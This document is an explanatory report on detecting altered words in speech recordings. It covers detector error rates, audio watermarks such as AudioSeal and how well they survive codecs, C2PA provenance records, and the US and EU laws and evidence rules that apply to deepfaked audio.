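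If a company screens 100,000 recordings and 100 of them contain a false word, the detector catches about 98 of those. It also wrongly flags 2.14% of the 99,900 genuine recordings, or about 2,138. Of the roughly 2,236 flagged recordings, only about 4% contain a false word.

In general, if p is the share of recordings that are edited and e is the equal error rate, the chance that a flag is right is

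p(1 − e) ÷ [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

The next table shows the results for that detector and for the one trained on older splices, which had a 23.72% error rate on the same edits.

| Chance of an edit before the test | Chance after a flag, 2.14% error rate | Chance after a flag, 23.72% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 84% | 26% |
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 76% |

For mass screening, the company could raise the threshold, though it would then miss more edits. If it wanted half its flags to be right while still catching 98 of the 100, it would need a detector that wrongly flagged only about 0.1% of genuine recordings, less than a twentieth of the present rate. Otherwise, staff would have to check more than 2,000 flagged recordings, most of them genuine, and they couldn't judge many of them by ear.

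On a podcast platform, many more of the flags would be correct because edited recordings are common there, but most would point to edits that nobody minds, such as a corrected date or a smoothed join.

The software is better suited to checking a single disputed recording. If the speaker in the payment call insists they said "second", the recording has "first", and the investigator thinks each is equally likely to be right, a flag from the better detector would raise the chance of an edit from 50% to about 98%. The evidence would be stronger still if the software located the change at that word without being told which word was in dispute.

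That calculation assumes a 2.14% error rate, which is doubtful for this recording. The figure comes from clean sentences read aloud and from four known editing programs. The payment call is a noisy phone recording, and the investigator may not know which program the forger used. If the true rate were nearer 23.72%, the flagged recording would still have about a one-in-four chance of being genuine. A forger can also generate several versions of "first", run them through a public detector and keep the one with the lowest score.

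An examiner can at least measure the detector's error rate on the same call. The examiner could take parts that nobody disputes, change words in them with every editor available, and count how many changes the detector finds and how often it flags untouched speech. If it catches nearly all the changes and doesn't flag the genuine speech, a flag on the disputed word "first" deserves to be taken seriously. If it doesn't flag "first", that is weaker evidence that the word is genuine, because the forger may have used an editor that the examiner didn't try.

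## Can watermarks and edit records show that words were added?

A watermark can show that software generated a word and where the word is in the recording, if the software added the watermark and it survived. A signed edit record can show which program changed a file and what kind of change it made. But a forger can use a tool that adds neither, so a recording that has neither may be genuine or altered.

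Detection software has trouble with editing tools it wasn't trained on. A watermark avoids this problem because its detector looks for a deliberately added signal, however natural the speech sounds. Adobe said in 2016 that it was working on watermarks for VoCo.

### How AudioSeal marks speech

*Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a watermark developed mainly at Meta and designed for finding short stretches of generated speech inside a longer recording.

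A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, and AudioSeal works with 16,000 of them per second. A neural network called the generator takes the speech, s, and produces a faint second signal of the same length, δ. The software adds the two:

marked speech = s + δ

For the half-second word "first" in the payment call, the speech s and the watermark δ each contain 8,000 numbers. If one sample of the speech is 0.200 and the matching sample of the watermark is 0.003, the marked sample is 0.203. People rarely hear a faint sound beneath a louder one of similar pitch, so the generator learns to make a watermark that stays quieter than the speech and close to it in pitch.

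A second network, the detector, estimates the probability that each audio sample carries the mark. The developers train the two networks together on one-second clips. They mark a clip, then pick five stretches of a tenth of a second. They restore the unmarked original in a stretch 40% of the time, replace it with silence 20% of the time, replace it with other audio 20% of the time, and leave it alone the remaining 20%. This teaches the detector to find where a mark starts and stops. They also distort the clips with noise, filters, speed changes or MP3 compression to train the networks to produce and detect marks that survive these changes.

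The detector's training makes this loss as small as possible:

Loss = −(1/T) Σ [yₜ ln pₜ + (1 − yₜ) ln(1 − pₜ)]

Here T is the number of samples, pₜ is the detector's probability that sample t is marked, and yₜ is 1 if that sample is marked and 0 if it isn't. For a marked sample, a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

The software locates the mark by flagging every sample whose probability of being watermarked is above 0.5. San Roman and colleagues tested this on ten-second clips with one second marked. They scored each result by dividing the time that was both marked and flagged by the time that was marked, flagged or both, so a perfect score is 1. AudioSeal scored 0.99, and an older watermark called WavMark scored 0.35. AudioSeal can also carry a 16-bit message that identifies which version of a speech model made the audio.

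### Why a single word is a hard case

AudioSeal has a separate test for whether a recording contains any watermark. It averages the probabilities over the whole file and, by default, reports a watermark if the average is above 0.5. If "first" is the only watermarked word in a ten-second clip, the average is about 0.05, even when the detector detects every sample of the word. In a ten-minute call, the average is below 0.001. The whole-file test would miss the inserted word, so a platform would have to run the localization test too.

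A short word also gives a detector less evidence. Lee, Jeong and Liu (2026), in *Tokens Change, Structure Endures*, show why for a watermark that works on codec tokens. A secret key assigns +1 or −1 to every frame. As the speech model picks its tokens, the software nudges it toward tokens with high values in the +1 frames and low values in the −1 frames. The detector later converts the audio back into tokens, looks up a related value h for each, and checks whether these values rise and fall with the key:

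Z = Σ bₜh(yₜ) ÷ √(Σ h(yₜ)²)

Here bₜ is the key's sign for frame t, and yₜ is the token the detector recovers. In unmarked speech, agreements and disagreements tend to cancel out, so Z averages zero, with a typical deviation of about 1. In marked speech, Z grows with the square root of the number of frames.

One of the models they tested uses 12.5 frames a second, so ten seconds of speech has 125 frames and a half-second word has about six. If Z averaged 9 for a marked ten-second clip, it would average about 2 for the word. A half-second of unmarked speech would reach 2 by chance roughly 2% of the time. A ten-minute call contains 1,200 half-second stretches, so more than 20 of them could score as high as the real insertion.

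*DuraMark* (2026), which hides its signal in the lengths of speech sounds, has the same difficulty. The paper reports better detection for longer speech. The shortest group in its test had 17 to 32 syllables, while the whole sentence "I did not approve the second payment" has ten.

Other designs work better on short audio. *SyncGuard* (2025) reports a system that recovered its watermark with 99.6% accuracy from segments as short as half a second, after the researchers added random noise. That is encouraging for a word as short as "first", but random noise is a fairly mild test.

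Wang and colleagues' 2024 speech editor, SSR-Speech, has a watermark made for this purpose. The system divides audio into 50 frames per second and labels each frame 1 if the software generated it or 0 if it came from the original recording. The codec's decoder hides these labels in the sound, and another network extracts them. The editor regenerates 0.12 seconds on each side of a new word, so adding a half-second "first" would leave 37 marked frames in a row. Deleting "not" should leave about 12 marked frames at the cut, which would show where the software edited the recording but not what it removed.

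Their detector was 99.9% accurate, and the watermark barely changed the software's estimate of sound quality (3.707 with it, 3.709 without). If the 0.1% error rate applies to single frames, about 30 of the 30,000 frames in a ten-minute call would be wrong. An examiner could probably tell those errors from a run of 37 frames. However, Wang and colleagues report no tests on compressed or re-recorded audio. They also released the model openly, so users can change the code that adds the watermark.

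### What a watermark survives

Messaging apps compress recordings, and people play them aloud and record them again. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested several watermarks on 1,000 clips of up to ten seconds. The table shows how often the detectors found the mark when set to raise a false alarm on 1% of unmarked clips, so a result near 1% means the watermark is effectively gone.

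| What happened to the marked speech | AudioSeal | WavMark | Juvela's new watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Heavy MP3 compression | 100% | 100% | 87.2% |
| Background noise | 99.9% | 98.3% | 88.5% |
| Room echo | 81.7% | 100% | 25.4% |
| An older neural codec at a low bitrate | 62.7% | 0.5% | 97.9% |
| Four other neural codecs | 1% to 2% | 0.2% to 2% | 63% to 84% |

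Ordinary compression therefore poses little threat to the established watermarks, but neural codecs can damage them. An MP3 file keeps a close copy of the original waveform, while a neural codec rebuilds the speech from a compact description that may leave out the watermark because listeners can't hear it.

Juvela trained the new watermark to survive two of the four codecs in the last row. It did better than the other watermarks in that row, but worse under echo and MP3 compression. A version trained on only one neural codec survived that codec 99.7% of the time, but survived most of the other codecs less than 7% of the time. Developers therefore can't assume that a watermark will survive a codec released after it.

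*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) also found that AudioSeal's watermark survived MP3 compression but was lost after one neural codec. The two studies got different results for another codec. The watermark survived it every time in Juvela's test, but only 55% to 91% of the time in this one, depending on the quality setting. A claim that a watermark "survives neural codecs" therefore means little unless it specifies the codec and its settings.

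Of these watermarks, Lee and colleagues' best survives repeated coding. They tested clips from three speech models, passing each clip eight times through the codec of the model that made it. Their detector still found the watermark in 80.7%, 84.7% and 99.8% of the three models' clips, while detection of an earlier token watermark fell below 10% for all three. But these clips, like Juvela's, were watermarked from beginning to end, and a watermark on a single word would probably be detected less often.

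Honest users could also erase a watermark by accident, because many neural editors pass the entire recording through a codec. For example, if one person replaces "second" with "first" in a tool that adds a watermark, and a colleague later smooths a different sentence in another editor, the colleague's edit could remove the watermark.

Re-recording also damages watermarks. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, played marked audio through loudspeakers and recorded it with a microphone half a meter away. For seven of the nine watermarks they tested, accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. WavMark and one other held up at that distance, but most results were poor at 2.5 and 5 meters. They used only five clips per watermark, so the exact scores are unreliable, but a drop from near-perfect accuracy to guessing is unlikely to be due to chance.

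San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping the detector secret, because anyone with a copy can use it to defeat the watermark. Secrecy makes independent checking harder, because an investigator, or the speaker accused of approving a payment, would have to ask the company to run the test and trust its answer.

They also warn that someone could add a watermark to genuine speech. A person who did say "first" could then point to the mark and claim that software had generated the word. Smoothing can mislead without anyone intending it, because an editor that marks everything it generates would mark a regenerated "did" that the speaker really said. A watermark is evidence about where the sound came from, and an investigator still has to find out whether the words changed.

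### What a C2PA record contains

A provenance record can hold much more detail than a watermark. It is signed data attached to a file that states where the file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and other organizations founded in 2021. If someone edits the payment call in a program that follows the standard, the process goes roughly like this:

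1. The program lists the original call as the source and keeps any record that came with it.
2. It logs the actions taken, such as "edited". It can add the time, its own name and whether AI generated the new material.
3. It calculates a hash of the finished audio, a short code computed from the file's data. Changing even one sample produces a different hash.
4. It signs the record, which includes the hash, with a secret digital key.

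Anyone who receives the file can recalculate the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, nobody has changed the audio or the record since they were signed, and the certificate identifies whose key signed them. This doesn't prove that the log is complete or accurate, because a program could leave an action out of its log and still produce a valid signature.

The standard lets a program give the start and end time of a change, so a record could mark the sound between 1.1 and 1.6 seconds as AI-generated. An investigator could then go straight to the word "first". But the times are optional, and the program doesn't have to list the old and new words. An entry that reads only "edited" could refer to a changed word or a removed cough.

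Platforms often make a new copy of an uploaded file and discard the attached data, including the edit record. A watermark could help recover the record but is too small to hold all of it. *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking* (2026) reports that published neural watermarks carry 16 to 40 bits, while the smallest self-contained signed message in its system needs 768. The paper describes a watermark that holds only a reference number for a signed record stored elsewhere. Sixteen bits allow 65,536 different numbers, so a busy service would need a longer mark. Someone also has to keep the database of records running for as long as people might dispute the recordings.

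A recording may lack an edit record because the recorder never made one, a platform removed it, or a forger used software that doesn't add one. A missing record is stronger evidence of forgery when more genuine recordings have one. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a recorded call was altered, and that an altered version would never carry a valid record. If 5% of genuine calls carry one, its absence raises the chance of alteration to only 51%, but if 95% do, it raises the chance to 95%. A missing record is therefore weak evidence about a clip from the internet, but could be strong evidence at a company whose phone system signs every call.

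### Signing the original recording

Generated speech carries a watermark only if the forger's tool adds one, whereas a recording can be signed as it is made by the recorder, whose operator often has a reason to want proof. In 2023, Leica began selling a camera that signs its photographs, and a call-recording system could do the same for audio. Zhang and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which the recorder watermarks genuine speech before anyone edits it. A replaced word might then show up as a gap in the watermark.

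A signature alone shows only that a file has changed since it was signed, and even converting the file to another format makes the signature check fail. To find out what changed, an investigator needs to compare the file with the signed original.

| Change to the payment call | Watermark in generated speech | Comparison with a signed original |
|---|---|---|
| Cut out "not" | Nothing to find | Shows the missing word |
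| Cut out "not" and smooth the join | May mark "did" and "approve" | Shows the missing word |
| Move a recorded phrase | Nothing to find | Shows where the phrase came from |
| Insert "first" with a tool that adds a mark | Can locate the new word | Shows both versions |
| Insert "first" with a tool that adds no mark | Nothing to find | Shows both versions |

For disputes about words, the signed original is clearly better, because it exposes deletions and doesn't depend on how the forger worked. It would also expose the change if the speaker typed "not" into their own copy, as long as the company had signed and kept its own. Its main weakness is that most existing recordings weren't signed at capture, and signing them later can't make up for that. A recorder also signs whatever reaches its microphone, including an altered recording played through a loudspeaker.

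San Roman and colleagues note that watermarks could also help governments track dissidents and companies identify whistleblowers. An employee who leaks a genuine call may want to prove it is real without revealing whose phone recorded it.

### What commercial tools add

Companies that sell speech tools have tended to mark whole files or generated clips, which is less useful than marking the changed words.

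Adobe attaches C2PA records, under the name Content Credentials, to much of what people generate in Firefly. ElevenLabs has said that it is adding signed data too. This data belongs to a file, so if someone generates "first" as a separate clip and pastes it into the payment call, the clip's record doesn't automatically carry over. The editing program would have to read that record and list the clip as a source.

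Resemble AI built a watermark called PerTh into Chatterbox, its free speech model. Unlike attached data, a watermark can stay with the sound when someone moves a clip into another recording. But as with SSR-Speech, users don't have to keep the watermark.

Descript marks some generated words inside a project, but it is unclear whether the exported audio includes these marks or any watermark. A file listing the generated words and their times would show an investigator which words were added, at least when the user is honest.

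### Matching voices after publication

Platforms can also search other people's uploads for a person's voice or face, which works even if the toolmaker hasn't watermarked its output. YouTube's likeness detection began with faces. According to YouTube, creators who want to use it supply a government ID and a short video of their face. The system then checks each new upload once, and the creator reviews any matches and can ask for their removal.

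YouTube announced in September 2026 that it would add voice to its likeness detection tool. Macdonald (2026), in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*, describes voice as an extra layer meant to make matches more accurate. In mid-November, Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, still described the tool as face matching, though by then it could block matching videos.

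On December 4, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube was also starting to roll out a tool that scans for AI imitations of a participating artist's singing voice. The artist can then request removal or leave the song up. *How recording artists are combating deepfakes on YouTube* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that musicians consent through participating record labels, so the tool isn't open to everyone.

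Even if YouTube extended voice matching to everyone, it would be poorly suited to finding one false word, because the edited payment call and the original would both match the speaker's voice. YouTube acknowledged a similar problem with faces. Its tool may show creators genuine footage of themselves, which they can't have removed under its privacy rules. A speaker who complained about an altered call might have to prove that it wasn't a genuine recording they disliked.

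Voice matching could still help by alerting the speaker to the recording. Someone who learned that a video contained their voice could listen to it, notice that "second" had become "first" and look for the original. But the search covers only public uploads, so it would miss a file that a forger emailed to an investigator.

YouTube also labels realistic AI-altered videos, relying partly on uploaders to disclose them. According to YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, uploaders answer yes or no to a question about AI use, and a yes adds a label to the video. An honest podcaster who replaced one word might get the same label as someone who generated an entire speech, and a forger can falsely answer no.

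## What does the law require of toolmakers, users and courts?

No U.S. federal law expressly requires companies to check for consent before cloning a voice, though regulators may be able to punish a company whose check is useless or misleading. The European Union requires toolmakers to mark synthetic audio. Users can commit a crime by altering a recording to defraud someone or mislead an official investigation, even if the voice is their own. American courts usually let a jury hear a disputed recording if a witness recognizes the voice.

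### Weak consent checks and consumer law

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, but every state has a similar law. The Consumer Federation of America argues that Speechify broke these laws by offering a consent check that accepted recordings of the wrong words.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, and the complaint takes them in turn:

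1. It causes substantial injury. Speechify can clone a voice from five seconds of audio, so almost anyone with a recorded voice could become a victim of fraud, harassment or defamation.
2. The victims can't reasonably avoid it. People whose voices are cloned may never have used Speechify and have no way to opt out.
3. The benefits don't outweigh the harm. The complaint says that stronger checks, such as a live recording from the voice owner, are practical and affordable.

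The second argument is the strongest. The third became stronger in September 2026, when Speechify itself introduced a stricter check for business customers. The first is easier to attack, because the complaint shows that its testers could generate scam calls but not that a criminal used Speechify to make one. Speechify could also argue that the criminal causes any injury.

A federal appeals court rejected a similar excuse in *FTC v. Neovi* (2010). Neovi's website let people create checks drawn on a bank account without properly verifying that they controlled it, and the court held the company responsible for the resulting fraud. But Neovi had ignored a great deal of actual fraud, and the FTC has since become more cautious about acting against AI tools. In December 2025 it withdrew its order against Rytr, whose writing software could generate fake reviews, partly because it no longer thought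 that a potential for misuse was enough to justify the order.

Deception also has three elements: a claim likely to mislead, a reasonable consumer who would be misled, and an effect on that consumer's decisions. The complaint says that a person told to read a script aloud would take it for a security test, like a CAPTCHA, and so would trust the service more. This is persuasive for the script but less so for the ticked box, which the complaint also calls deceptive, because a box asking users to declare that they have permission suggests that the company is taking their word for it.

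The deception claim is also limited to customers who trusted Speechify's safeguards, which the speaker on the payment call may never have seen. That speaker would have to rely on the unfairness claim.

Some of the complaint's best evidence comes from Speechify's own pages. Its terms forbid deceptive clones made without the voice owner's explicit consent, but the company advertises that its technology can "clone anyone's voice in seconds". It promoted a "Barack Obama voice simulator", which appeared in the product as "Mr. President", and the complainants found no sign of a license. Speechify also requires business customers, but not individual users, to disclose that its voices are AI-generated. These facts suggest the company understood the risks.

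### Is the user or the company the speaker?

Speechify might answer that its users chose the words. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so people defamed in a social media post usually can't sue the platform.

The complaint argues that Speechify helps create the audio. Section 230 doesn't protect a company for content it is responsible for creating or developing, even in part. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a website made users choose discriminatory housing preferences from menus, and a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the website from liability for the resulting content. The complaint also cites *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), in which the same court let parents sue over Snapchat's speed filter because their claim concerned the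 product's design, not what users had posted.

Speechify could reasonably respond that the *Roommates.com* court also said a neutral tool doesn't lose protection just because someone uses it unlawfully, and that a text box that accepts any sentence looks fairly neutral. But a typed lie deceives few people until software speaks it in a trusted voice, and Speechify produces that voice. The complaint probably has the stronger argument where the word "first" was inserted. It would be much weaker against an editor that only let a user cut "not" out of an uploaded recording.

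The complaint overstates the importance of a clause it quotes, which preserves state laws "consistent with" Section 230. The next sentence of the statute blocks state claims that are inconsistent with Section 230, so the clause helps only if the complaint's main argument succeeds.

### Rights in a voice

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, gives people a property right in their voices, including simulations of them. They can also sue a company that supplies software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce a person's voice without authorization.

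Most cases will probably depend on that phrase. A website that offers only unlicensed celebrity voices fits it well. Descript can argue that its primary function is editing podcasts, and Speechify that its main business is reading text aloud. The Consumer Federation of America accuses Speechify of violating the Act, but Speechify's weak consent check doesn't by itself show that unauthorized cloning is the product's primary purpose.

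The best-known American lawsuit over cloned voices depended more on a contract. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025), people who turned out to work for Lovo, one of the companies Consumer Reports later tested, hired the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage through the freelance marketplace Fiverr in 2019 and 2020. The actors say Lovo then sold clones of their voices. Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains that the actors' online messages with the buyers had set explicit limits on how the recordings could be used. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken found it plausible that these messages formed binding contracts.

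The judge also let the actors pursue claims under New York's privacy and consumer protection laws, but dismissed their federal trademark claims. According to *The Law Speaks Up* (Anmolsingh, 2025), he held that their voices did not function as trademarks, and that copyright protects a recording but not the voice in it. An AI voice that only imitates a recording therefore doesn't automatically infringe copyright.

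Accounts differ on which copyright claims survived. BBC's *Federal judge says voice-over artists' AI lawsuit can move forward* reported that claims about training data would proceed. The actors' lawyers, in Pollock Cohen's *Voice Actors Advance Some Claims in AI Clone, Copyright Suit* (2025), said that one copyright claim survived and that they had permission to rewrite another. The lawyers' account is more precise and probably more reliable.

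None of these rulings decided whether Lovo had done what the actors alleged, and a court may not decide that for a long time. Lovo filed for bankruptcy, and Judge Oetken paused the case on May 28, 2026, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. The company estimated its assets at $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026), so the actors may collect little even if they win.

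The speaker on the payment call would have a weaker case than Lehrman and Sage, who had messages limiting the use of their recordings. The speaker has no agreement with the company whose tool changed "second" to "first". New York's privacy law covers the use of a voice for advertising or trade, not an altered call that a colleague emails to an investigator.

Congress could create a national right through the NO FAKES Act, which members of both parties reintroduced in April 2025. The bill is not known to have passed, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if it hasn't. Under the bill, a real recording of someone counts as a digital replica if the "fundamental character" of their performance or appearance has been materially altered. A court could find that changing one word meets this test if the word determines who approved a payment, or that one word in a long call is too small a change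 to meet it.

### Europe's duty to mark synthetic sound

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide a tool for generating or manipulating audio to mark its output in a form that software can detect. It also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Both duties began to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave companies until December 2 to start marking the output of tools already on the market. The maximum fine for a company is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

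The marking duty has an exception for tools that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or don't substantially alter the user's material or its meaning. Smoothing a join between unchanged words seems to qualify. Replacing "second" with "first" changes the meaning, so the part of the exception about substantial alteration doesn't cover it.

The first half of the exception, for "standard editing", is better read as covering changes like noise removal, which leave a speaker's statements alone. On that reading, the law requires a mark for the new "first", although it doesn't clearly require the mark to show where the word is. A toolmaker could still argue that word replacement is now standard editing for podcasts, because Descript and its competitors have offered it for years. But that reading would let a tool generate false statements without marking them, as long as enough people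 used it.

The disclosure duty has no exception for standard editing. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated content that resembles a real person, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. A producer who uses software to rewrite a guest's answer should therefore tell the audience. A podcaster who uses it to correct a date may technically have to disclose that too, though punishing them for it would be odd. The duty doesn't cover personal, non-professional use, so it may not reach someone who alters a call at home for a private quarrel.

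Article 50 has no general exemption for open models, but users can remove these models' watermarks, and someone who plans to deceive an investigator won't attach a disclosure. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA* notes that California has also begun to require watermarks. Such laws should at least increase the number of watermarked files from honest users.

### Should developers have to prove consent?

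Mondaq, a site that publishes lawyers' commentary, describes a British campaign called Save Our Voices Now. The campaign wants the law to give everyone the right to own their voice, require AI developers to prove that a voice's owner consented, and let British courts enforce these rules against any platform that serves British users.

The second demand would change who loses when there is no evidence. At present, a person who suspects a company cloned their voice may not know how it trained its model or what its customer declared. If the company had to prove consent, a missing consent recording would count against it. A ticked box would probably not be enough, because it records only what the user claimed.

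Denmark is considering a milder approach in which the person whose likeness is misused must notice the misuse and prove it. The Danish parliament had scheduled the final reading of the bill for December 3, 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK performers seek right to challenge unauthorized deepfakes of their likeness*.

English law gives people no general right in their voice or image. The British government admitted in a March 2026 report, quoted in Mondaq's *AI, Deepfakes And Image Rights*, that most people lack meaningful control over either. The government has promised a consultation on digital replicas by the end of the year but has not committed to creating a new right. More than 5,000 members of the performers' union Equity have signed a letter asking for one.

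The campaign's proposal would have helped Lehrman and Sage more than it would help the podcast guest. A producer who has the guest's recorded consent statement could prove consent to the clone, but the guest would still have no say over the words. To protect the guest, the law would have to require proof that the guest approved the particular sentence, which the campaign has not proposed. If a forger runs an open model at home, the developer may not know that the clone exists.

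### When an edit becomes a crime

Several American states have begun to punish harmful deepfakes directly. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Pennsylvania's digital forgery law covers computer-generated audio that closely resembles a real person and is made and distributed without that person's consent. The offender must intend to defraud or injure someone, or know that the fake will help someone else do so. Using the fake to commit fraud or theft can make the offense a third-degree felony. Washington State has a similar law.

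Pennsylvania's law could cover a colleague who changes the speaker's "second" to "first" to get the speaker fired. It applies less clearly when the speaker types "not" into their own words, because they agreed to the fake.

Older laws against evidence tampering don't have this gap. In Pennsylvania, it is a crime to alter a record to impair its truth in an official investigation, if the person believes the investigation has begun or is about to begin. It is also a crime to present a record one knows is false in order to mislead a public official. Neither offense depends on whose voice is in the recording. If the speaker gives police the version with the added "not", it is no defense that they consented to the clone, typed the word and approved the result. Their approval would help prove that they altered the recording on purpose.

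A harsher federal law, Section 1519 of Title 18, allows up to 20 years in prison for knowingly altering or falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation. It applies even before an investigation starts if the person acted in contemplation of one.

These laws also cover deletion. Liability depends on whether someone altered the record and why, so cutting out "not" with a 20-year-old audio program is as serious as generating a new word. In this respect, the laws fit the problem better than those written for deepfakes.

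The investigator in the payment case, however, might work for the speaker's employer rather than the government. Lying to a company's investigator is usually not evidence tampering unless the speaker expects an official inquiry to follow. It may be fraud if the aim is to get money or property. Otherwise, the speaker may risk only their job.

A guest whose words a producer has altered would normally have to sue. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a case about a journalist accused of inventing quotations, the US Supreme Court held that changing a person's words does not show that the writer knowingly published a falsehood unless the change materially alters the meaning. Under that rule, a producer would be safe tidying a guest's grammar but not changing which payment the guest approved. The guest would still have to prove the other parts of a defamation claim, including harm to their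 reputation.

### How a recording gets into court

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an item to produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that the item is what the party says it is. A recording meets this standard if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, even if the judge isn't convinced. The jury then decides how much weight to give the recording.

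One example the rule gives of how to meet this standard is a witness who knows the speaker's voice and identifies it on the recording. In the payment case, the colleague could truthfully do this for the version with "first" in it. By comparing the recording with their memory of how the speaker talks, the colleague can recognize the voice, but can't determine whether the speaker said "first" or "second" on a particular day.

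A witness who took part in the call is better placed to judge the recording, but may remember the conversation and not the exact word. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, acknowledges that a person with knowledge of a recording "may well think that the item is genuine" when it is a deepfake.

Other rules already help a party who suspects an edit. Under Rule 1003, a copy is normally as admissible as the original unless someone raises a genuine question about the original's authenticity. The speaker could use this rule to demand the phone company's or employer's own file. If the other side openly plays only an excerpt, Rule 106 lets the speaker have the omitted parts played too when fairness requires it. These rules help most when the original recording still exists. If it was lost without bad faith, the court may accept other evidence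 of what it contained.

### Two proposed rules

The committee has drafted Rule 901(c), a stricter procedure for suspected deepfakes. A party who says generative AI fabricated all or part of a recording would first have to offer enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they did, the other side would have to convince the judge that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

Suppose the judge thinks there is a 40% chance that the speaker said "first", but a reasonable juror could trust the colleague and decide the speaker more likely than not did. The jury hears the recording under the present rule, but under Rule 901(c) the judge would keep it out if the speaker had met the first requirement.

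The draft covers recordings fabricated "in whole or in part", so it applies even if only one word is generated. But it is limited to generative AI, so it does not cover edits that only cut audio.

| Change to the payment call | EU duty to mark the sound | Tampering law, if meant to mislead police | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut out "not" in an ordinary audio program | No | Yes | No |
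| Cut out "not" and have AI smooth the join | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Generate "first" in place of "second" | Probably | Yes | Yes |

The committee is considering whether the rule should cover all AI instead of only generative AI. That wouldn't help with the case in the first row. It would make more sense to apply the procedure to any material alteration, because removing a "not" misleads a jury equally, whichever program is used.

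Proposed Rule 707 addresses the reliability of results that a party admits came from AI. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* points out that the rule would not help a court decide whether a disputed recording is a deepfake. It could, however, govern the detection software one side uses to challenge the recording.

If the speaker offered a detector's result at trial without an expert, the latest draft would require them to show that the method was reliable and suited to the case. They would ordinarily need an expert to do so. In its note, the committee tells judges to ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances. This is the right question for audio detectors because their error rates can rise sharply with background noise or an unfamiliar editing tool. However, a speaker who can't afford an expert may have no way to use the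 detector's result as evidence.

Neither rule is close to taking effect. The committee published an earlier version of Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, then decided in May 2026 to revise and study it further. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. The committee has never published Rule 901(c) for comment, but it wants to keep a finished draft ready in case courts need it.

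Both drafts came up again in Boston on October 15, 2026. Representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned the committee that fakes were becoming harder to identify. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) says the committee appeared split, perhaps because only 15 of 931 surveyed judges had reported a deepfake challenge. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

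The survey is a fair reason not to hurry, but it counts only cases where someone objected, so it would miss edits that nobody noticed.

### A case the court could not fully examine

*Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, shows how hard it can be for a court to investigate suspected fakes. The plaintiffs, who had no lawyer, submitted audio and video testimony that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected was fake. Jeffrey reports in *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony* that a supposed witness spoke in a monotone, had a blurry face and kept repeating the same expressions.

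According to Mondaq's *Altered States Of Evidence*, the judge then ordered the plaintiffs to hand over the files' metadata (the stored details of when and how a file was made) and told the people involved to appear in person. Some of the metadata didn't match the exhibits and seemed to be fabricated. She found that AI had produced at least two exhibits and dismissed the case in September 2025. The court said it lacked the time, money and expertise to determine whether the other suspicious exhibits were authentic.

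The fakes she identified were crude. An altered recording of a payment call would have no strange face to arouse suspicion, and having the speaker appear in person wouldn't settle anything, because everyone agrees that the call took place. Metadata might show that someone had saved the file in an editing program, but people also use those programs to trim silence. The court would then need the kind of forensic examination that it couldn't afford in *Mendones*.

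### When a genuine recording is called fake

The opposite danger is that someone who did say "I did not approve the first payment" will claim that software changed a word. Lawyers call the advantage dishonest people gain from such doubts the "liar's dividend".

National Law Review's *The Rules of Evidence Are AI-Resilient* describes a hard case for a judge. A victim has voicemails in which a former partner makes threats. The calls came from a blocked number, the victim's phone is gone, and only emailed copies remain. The defendant says the voice is a clone. Excluding the voicemails could keep real threats from the jury, but admitting them could lead to an innocent person's conviction if they are fake.

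Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, which covers the same survey of judges, reports that most federal judges won't exclude a recording just because someone calls it a "deepfake". Courts have also limited attempts to create general doubt in front of a jury. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a judge overturned a defense win after the defense lawyer had told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

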